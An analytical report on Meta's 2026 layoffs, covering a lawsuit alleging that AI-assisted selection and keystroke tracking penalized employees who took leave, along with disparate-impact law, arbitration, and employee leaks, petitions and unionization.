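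| AI-assisted performance reviews | Ratings and measures of output | AI did not calculate performance scores |

A token is a short piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, so an employee's token count roughly measures how much they use AI tools. Suppose two employees each use 100,000 tokens per week worked, but one is on parental leave for 13 weeks of a 26-week period. Their totals are 2.6 million and 1.3 million, so the employee who took leave looks half as active unless the company divides each total by the weeks worked. The plaintiffs say that Meta did not make this correction.

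They have not shown that it used the totals. Twenty-six cases also cannot show how often Meta cut people who had been on leave. If 5,000 employees had taken leave in the previous two years, a 10% cut that ignored leave would still have included about 500 of them, and some would have had alarming stories. Press accounts of the complaint omit the most important number, the layoff rate for everyone who took leave.

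### Meta's account of the selection

Doan says that "human business leaders" made the selections using criteria Meta had set before anyone was chosen. They could consider job level, past performance, the latest rating, tenure, location, job function and specialized skills. They could also consider how many people a manager supervised and how far below Zuckerberg an employee ranked. She denies that AI selected anyone, helped anyone select, ranked employees or recommended the criteria.

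The two sides may agree on more than they seem to, because executives several levels up could have made the list from ratings and job levels, without AI and without knowing the people on it. That would fit the plaintiffs' complaint that the list did not come from "managers who knew the work". It would also explain why William Sevedge's supervisor had no warning of his dismissal, as lawyers for Sevedge, one of the Senate's sources, allege.

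Doan also says that the people making the selections could not see who had taken leave, and that Meta judged everyone "uniformly". Both points help Meta answer an accusation of deliberate discrimination. They help less if the ratings already penalized absence, because people who couldn't see that a colleague had been away for half the year couldn't allow for it.

How Meta set the ratings is therefore crucial. The plaintiffs allege that Meta made AI use an important measure of performance through an internal program called Checkpoint. CXM points out that Doan's July declaration does not address whether employees' use of AI affected their ratings. That omission is not an admission, and Meta had already denied the previous week that it based performance reviews on AI use, according to Wiessner in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*.

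The judge had ordered Meta to explain why it selected four plaintiffs whose work visas it sponsored, and Doan gave a reason for each:

- **Doe 4**, a scientist on parental leave, had a lower performance record than the peers Meta kept. His 2025 rating was "Consistently Met Expectations".
- **Doe 9**, a designer, lacked specialized experience that the business now needed.
- **Doe 15**, an engineer, had a rating of "Met Most Expectations", which Meta treats as below expectations. The company says he received it before his health condition and his request for leave.
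- **Doe 26**, a scientist, had returned from parental leave less than two weeks before her notice. Meta says it chose her on job level and past performance, and cut nearly 40% of her team.

The explanation for Doe 15 is the strongest because, if Meta has the dates right, the rating came before the leave, so the leave cannot have lowered it. The explanation for Doe 4 is harder to judge because his rating, the lowest Meta considers acceptable, may reflect either ordinary work or the months he was absent that year.

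Doan adds that 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it kept their jobs. That figure means little without the number who lost theirs, because the share cut would be 7% if Meta laid off one such person and 35% if it laid off seven.

### The keystroke claim

Meta had promised not to use data from MCI, its tracking program, to assess employees' performance. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a productivity score based on keystrokes and screen activity to help decide whom to lay off. If they are right and the score used MCI data, Meta broke its promise within a month.

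The dates make this unlikely for most of them. Doan says Meta launched the software on 22 April, when the selection was "already well underway" and leaders had confirmed some of the decisions. The notices went out 28 days later. Someone who took leave in 2025 and was back by April would have produced as many keystrokes in those four weeks as anyone else. Only people who were away then would have had unusually low numbers.

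The dates do not rule out the claim for those people, because leaders may still have had decisions to make after 22 April. Meta's better argument is that neither HR nor the business leaders had access to the data. A log of who opened the data would be good evidence for that, but Meta has not published one.

The start date of the data exposure that led Meta to pause MCI in June is not publicly known. If the exposure had begun by early May, a manager could have looked at the data despite the rules, though nothing suggests that any did.

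The plaintiffs may also be describing monitoring that predates MCI. According to one employee's analysis, Meta had attached MCI to security software already on work laptops. If that software recorded activity before April, MCI's launch date would not rebut a claim about the software's data. Doan's denial that AI calculated anyone's performance score might not rebut it either, since counting keystrokes doesn't require AI. Meta could still rely on her statement that leaders could not depart from the approved criteria, which did not include keystrokes.

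### Disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. The US Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. An employee who brings such a claim does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

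| Group | Employees | Laid off | Layoff rate | Share who kept their jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Took leave | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 80% |
| Took no leave | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 90% |

People who took leave were twice as likely to lose their jobs, but the layoff passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies have long used. The rule compares how often each group gets the favorable outcome, which in a layoff is keeping one's job. A practice looks suspect if one group's rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Here 80% of those who took leave kept their jobs, compared with 90% of the others, so the ratio is about 89%. With 90% of the others staying, the company could cut up to 28% of those who took leave and still pass.

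The rule is a poor test for layoffs in which most people keep their jobs, and courts do not have to follow it. They also consider whether chance could explain the difference. If leave had made no difference at the invented company, about 110 of the 1,000 would have lost their jobs, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 20. Instead, 200 lost their jobs, so something connected with leave almost certainly affected who was laid off.

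Title VII poses another difficulty for the Meta plaintiffs because it protects women, among others, but does not protect people who take leave as a group. The plaintiffs therefore argue that penalizing leave falls more heavily on women, who take more of it for pregnancy and caregiving. It does, but the gap in layoff rates between women and men is smaller than the gap between employees who took leave and those who did not. Suppose that 4,000 of the invented company's employees are women and that women make up 700 of the 1,000 who took leave. With the same layoff rates as before, the company cuts 11.75% of its women and 10.5% of its men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

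A claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act would be more direct, because the act bars employers from counting protected leave against someone when deciding whom to dismiss. An employee who can prove that Meta did so would not need statistics about women to support the claim.

If the plaintiffs prove a disparate impact, Meta can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiffs could still win by showing that Meta refused to use a fairer method that met the same need, such as dividing output by weeks worked.

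President Trump's administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but employees can still bring their own, and several states have similar laws. California adopted rules in 2025 that apply its discrimination law to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide. It would therefore not be enough for Meta to show that a person made the final choice there if software had given that person a discriminatory ranking.

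Nicolas Franchet, a former senior director who sued over Meta's 2025 layoffs, alleges that employees aged 40 or over were 1.5 times as likely to lose their jobs as younger ones. According to LatestLY, the figure comes from data Meta gave departing staff. The 26 lack a comparable figure. Federal law requires employers to disclose ages, but not who took leave, when they ask a group of workers to give up age-discrimination claims in return for severance pay.

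### In court and in arbitration

The 26 had signed agreements to take disputes with Meta to private arbitration, and had already begun arbitration when they sued. They asked the court only to keep them employed in the meantime. Their agreements allow this under a narrow exception for urgent orders, which Wiessner says employers more often use when they accuse someone of stealing trade secrets. Meta might rely on the same exception if it pursued a leaker who had taken trade secrets.

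On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which their lawyers presented as a partial victory, but he did not think they had met the higher standard of being likely to win. He wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to contradict Meta's account. He also wrote that the arbitration would need to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses, according to Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*.

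To get an emergency order, the plaintiffs also had to show harm that money could not repair later. They listed five kinds, and Orrick rejected four, including lost health insurance and unvested shares, because an arbitrator could award compensation. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes him as writing, "Loss of immigration is different." The four visa holders would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. If their jobs ended on 22 July, that period ran out around 20 September.

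Orrick had Meta's explanations for the four by 24 August. At a hearing that day, he said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get an injunction because the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. Miller reports that Orrick thought the plaintiffs could pursue an independent audit of the layoff decisions in arbitration. A good audit could compare layoff rates for people who had taken leave and people who had not, then check whether any gap remained among those with similar jobs and ratings. As of early December 2026, no later ruling on the injunction is publicly known.

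The public may never see the results of such an audit because arbitration is confidential. The plaintiffs must also bring their claims individually. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who is not named among their counsel, told Black that he expected the cases to end in confidential agreements that would set little precedent. An employee who proved that Meta's ratings penalized leave might not be able to share the evidence with a colleague making the same claim.

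The plaintiffs' lawyers have asked current and former Meta employees to come forward if they know how the company used AI to select people for the layoffs. "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information," they said. They made the appeal in the same week that IBTimes UK reported Bosworth's wish to sue leakers. An employee who gave the lawyers internal documents would break Meta's confidentiality rule, although discrimination law may protect people who help colleagues bring a claim.

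## Whether leaks and protest changed what Meta did

In February 2025 Andrew Bosworth told Meta's employees that people think a leak will "put pressure on us to change things", but that "the opposite is more likely", according to *Meta goes to war with leakers*.

His reason was that Meta "has always played the repeat game". In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so they learn from each choice what to expect next. If Meta drops an unpopular plan after someone leaks it, employees learn that leaking works, and more of them will try it. On this view, Meta should sometimes refuse a change it would otherwise make, to discourage later leaks.

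The reasoning is sound if enough people leak in order to force a change. Suppose dropping a plan would be worth $10 million to a company in better morale, and each leak costs it $3 million. If giving way after a leak would encourage four more, those leaks would cost $12 million, and the company would do better to keep the plan even if employees were right about it. If it would encourage only three more, they would cost $9 million, and the company should drop the plan. But someone who leaks out of anger, or to warn the public, may not care whether Meta gives way.

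A company can also make the change without encouraging more leaks if it keeps employees from knowing that a leak caused it, for example by waiting a few months or giving another reason. An executive who believes that giving in to leaks encourages more of them therefore has a motive to deny that pressure worked, so Bosworth's explanations of why Meta changed course are weak evidence.

Nobody outside Meta can properly test whether leaks make change less likely, because that would require comparing leaked plans with similar plans that didn't leak, and outsiders rarely hear about those. But they can check whether Meta changed its plans after a leak or a protest, and whether something else explains the change better.

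At least one leak changed what Meta did. In April 2026, the company announced layoffs early because the news had got out. The leak changed only the timing of the announcement, and Meta still made the cuts, so this case is weak evidence against Bosworth's argument.

### The petition and the flyers

Employees also protested openly in 2026, mainly against MCI, the program that recorded their computer use. On 12 May they posted flyers in at least five US offices, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). The flyers turned up in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers, and read, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" HRD Canada's *Meta workers revolt against AI surveillance* notes that this was about a week before Meta was due to send layoff notices. The Next Web (2026) called the protest the first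 visible internal pushback against the program.

The organizers used flyers to urge colleagues to sign an online petition. In both the flyers and the petition, they cited the National Labor Relations Act and said it protects workers who organize for better conditions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A petition fits that law much better than a leaked recording does because it is plainly joint action and need not reveal anything confidential.

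The protest depended partly on people sharing information with outsiders. Reuters had photographs of the flyers, and someone posted the petition on a public forum. The effect of the protest is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the leaks that publicized it.

The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by 3 June, more than 1,600 by mid-June and more than 1,800 by mid-September. The last figure is about 2.3% of Meta's workforce at the end of March. The share among tracked employees would be higher if most signers worked in the United States, where Meta installed the software. The count may also understate the opposition, because people are reluctant to sign a complaint while their employer is choosing whom to lay off.

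Around five-sixths of the signatures came before Meta first relaxed the rules in early June. The concession may have satisfied some people who would otherwise have signed, or most of those willing to sign may have already done so.

The size of a protest is a poor guide to whether it will work. More than 600 laid-off Oracle employees signed a letter asking for better severance, Bansal reports, and the company said it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, and nothing happened. At the Scottish game studio Build Rocket Boy, management removed monitoring software after a grievance from 40 people, according to *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter from the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The Oracle workers had already lost their jobs, so they could no longer threaten to resign, as most of Meta's petitioners presumably still could.

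### The union drive in Britain

In May 2026 some of Meta's UK employees began trying to unionize with help from United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), part of the Communication Workers Union. They recruited through the website Leanin.uk, a reference to *Lean In*, the book by Meta's former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* quotes Eleanor Payne, a UTAW organizer, who blamed management for job cuts and "draconian surveillance".

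Meta did not install MCI on British employees' computers, though the software could capture their messages to US colleagues. The layoffs and the forced moves to AI teams probably mattered more to them than MCI did. One organizer in London, who had changed their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep", told Bansal that colleagues had long accepted the risk of a layoff in return for high pay, but were ready to organize once the company added monitoring and what the organizer called "absolute disrespect".

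The organizer said they needed only 500 sign-ups for Meta to recognize the union, which would oblige the company to negotiate with it over pay and conditions. Meta has about 5,000 staff in the UK, so 500 is about 10% of them, the share of members a British union has traditionally needed before it can apply for compulsory recognition. After applying, the union normally still has to show that it has majority support, often by winning a ballot, unless the employer agrees to recognize it.

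By mid-June the drive had hundreds of sign-ups, and the organizer hoped for thousands. No later count is public, and as of early December UTAW is not known to have asked Meta for recognition. The union does publicize such requests, and *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition* (UTAW, 2026) announced one at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, on the day workers made it. Staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for recognition of two unions that spring. The Meta drive has probably not reached that stage, although organizers might keep a request quiet while they negotiate.

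Meta has meanwhile made an agreement with a different union, Prospect, which represents more than 160,000 workers and already had some members at Meta. On 21 September Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*, reported that Prospect would be able to talk to the company's UK staff about membership and recruit them. The agreement does not give Prospect the right to bargain for them.

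A change in the law probably explains Meta's September agreement with Prospect better than the UTAW drive does. Since 30 October 2026, independent unions have been able to request access to any employer with at least 21 workers, even one with no union members, as Mishcon de Reya's *The new trade union right of access* (2026) explains. Meta's agreement gave Prospect roughly what the union could have requested under the law 39 days later. Google signed a similar agreement with Prospect within days of the change, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

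The drive may still have influenced Meta's timing or its choice of union. A Meta spokesperson told Kelly that the agreement built on discussions that began earlier in the year, but did not say whether those talks started before or after UTAW's campaign. Even if they started afterwards, the approaching law would have given Meta a reason to hold them.

One union's access to a workplace does not automatically prevent another from getting access, according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade union access rights new reforms confirmed* (2026), so UTAW can still ask for it. UTAW would face a bigger obstacle if Meta later recognized Prospect, because an existing bargaining agreement can block a rival union's application to represent the same workers.

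### How the tracking rules changed

The tracking program is the best case for the view that pressure worked, because Meta relaxed its rules while employees were protesting against them.

| Date in 2026 | Rule | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | No opting out on a work laptop | Meta announced the program that day |
| By 3 June | Pauses of up to 30 minutes, and requests for exemption | Flyers, more than 1,500 signatures, and a Reuters report on European employees' messages |
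| Disputed | Pauses of any length, by Bosworth's account | Depends on the date |
| 22 June | Whole program paused | An engineer found that employees across the company could read the data |
| By 15 September | Still suspended, and optional if it returns | Nearly three months without the program |

Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, described the June change using an internal memo that the BBC had seen. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) reported that the exemptions were limited and meant for staff who handled sensitive work. Employees could request permanent exclusion, but Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

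The phrase in Hale's title is the best evidence that protest mattered, since Meta itself linked the change to employees' complaints. A company may prefer to say that it listened to staff than that it feared a regulator. Still, the change fits employees' complaint that they could not turn the software off when they opened a bank statement or an immigration document.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation, although the timing fits it even better. Reuters reported on 29 May that MCI could capture messages from employees in Europe, and the BBC had the memo within five days. But a pause button on a US employee's laptop does not protect a colleague in Dublin whose message appears on it. If European privacy law had been Meta's main worry, filtering out those messages would have been a better response.

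Bosworth's explanation that Meta needed more varied data, not just more of it, doesn't fit the 30-minute pause either. An employee who pauses the tool stops it from recording whatever they are doing, however many examples Meta already has. Meta may also have had the fewest recordings of the sensitive tasks that people most want to hide.

Leaks probably helped the protest but weren't essential to it. Employees learned about MCI from Meta's own announcement and could have complained even if no reporter had heard of it. The leaks brought in journalists and privacy lawyers, which made the dispute more embarrassing for the company. The leaks may have made Meta give way sooner, but staff complaints are enough to explain why it offered a pause.

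This does not refute Bosworth's argument about leaks. Meta told staff that it had heard their concerns, and an employer that wants fewer leaks should reward people who complain internally. The June memo is close to what Meta would do if it followed his repeat-game reasoning. The memo had a different drawback, since employees could conclude that petitions work and ask for more.

The petitioners said the 30-minute pause did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", Business Standard reports. Avoiding recording for an eight-hour day would have required 16 pauses in a row. The British unions' June newsletter, also called *Workers and Machines*, said Meta had scaled back the tracking "sort of".

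### The dispute over dates

In his June interview, Bosworth said the "infinite pause" came "a couple of weeks" after launch. Meta dates the launch to 22 April, so two weeks later would be 6 May, six days before the flyers appeared. If Bosworth's date is right, the flyers cannot have caused the change.

Bosworth's account is probably wrong. If employees had been able to pause the tool indefinitely since early May, Meta would have had no reason to offer them a half-hour pause in June. The BBC saw the June memo when it was new, while Bosworth was speaking from memory.

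The Next Web treats the unlimited pause as a later step than the 30-minute one. If that is right, Meta introduced it between early June and 22 June, when the whole program stopped. That was six to nine weeks after launch, longer than the "couple of weeks" Bosworth described, but he could easily have misjudged the time when looking back on a busy spring. He may also have meant only that employees could keep renewing the 30-minute pause. No published memo confirms that Meta ever offered an unlimited pause, so the 30-minute version is the only opt-out supported by good evidence.

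### The pause and what followed

A technical failure best explains the pause on 22 June. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, linked the pause to the exposure of employees' data, as did Meta's own statement. The program had kept running for six weeks after the flyers appeared.

A leaker may have hastened Meta's decision to pause the program. Business Insider had screenshots of the problem and published its story the same day, and it is unclear whether Meta had made the decision before the reporters contacted it. But once an engineer had found private conversations open to the whole company, Meta had good reason to stop collecting more, even without a news story.

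The exposure is a less convincing explanation for why MCI stayed off. Engineers can usually fix folder permissions in days, and a careful investigation need not take all summer. By September Meta had also indicated that participation would be optional if the program came back. Making it optional would not stop a researcher from putting data in the wrong place, so employees' objections probably influenced that decision more than the exposure did. Meta may also have found the recordings less useful than it had hoped, in which case it gave up little.

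The order of events proves very little about whether leaks or protest led Meta to change its rules. From late April to late June, hardly three weeks passed without a published leak or a report of protest at the company, so a rule change on any day in that period would have come soon after one or the other.

### Morale and the Applied AI memo

In June 2026 Bosworth told an internal meeting that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". In a memo that month he called the rollout of Applied AI, the division Meta had moved thousands of people into, "atrocious" and promised better communication and perks.

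The executive who used the word "atrocious" had announced the division himself, and he was criticizing how Meta had carried out the move. An apology for that does not commit the company to reversing it. Some employees wanted to leave the new teams. One wrote in an internal chat that Bansal saw, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" Workers told Bansal that the job involved labeling data for Meta's AI model, which perks and better explanations would not change.

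The petition is a poor explanation for the memo because the petition was about tracking, not job transfers. Meta didn't need a leak to learn of the complaints either, since Bosworth could read them on the company's own platforms. Fear of resignations is the most likely reason for the memo. Meta had just cut a tenth of its staff and moved nearly as many to new work, and good engineers can find other jobs. The London organizer said employees had a choice between quitting and doing something about the situation. Meta would have had reason to worry about resignations even if nobody had protested.

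Resignation figures from Applied AI before and after the memo would help test this. If few people were leaving, the memo looks more like a response to criticism.

### Less openness with staff

Meta's leaders say leaks make them less open with employees. They gave leaks as the reason for changing the question sessions in 2025. In April 2026 Zuckerberg told staff it was not in their interest for him to explain the tracking program in the usual detail. If Meta's leaders are right about the effect of leaks, people who leak to make the company more accountable also cause their colleagues to be told less.

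The harm is real, but it is unlikely to deter leakers. If a leak makes the company's meetings a little less useful to each of 70,000 employees, the leaker bears only one seventy-thousandth of the harm and may value the leak far more than that. The rest falls on other employees, including those who kept quiet. Withholding information would deter leaks better if employees blamed the leakers, but many blamed Meta when it changed the question sessions.

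Secrecy can also encourage leaks, because employees who can't get an answer inside the company have more reason to look for one in the press. Leaks sometimes make Meta more open, as when it told employees about the layoffs sooner than it had planned.

Fear of leaks is a good reason for Meta to keep quiet about an unreleased headset or a new training method, but a less convincing one for withholding the privacy reviews of MCI, which employees had asked to see. A competitor would learn little from a summary of who could open the recordings and how Meta protected them. If the safeguards were good, a leak of that summary would have helped the company.
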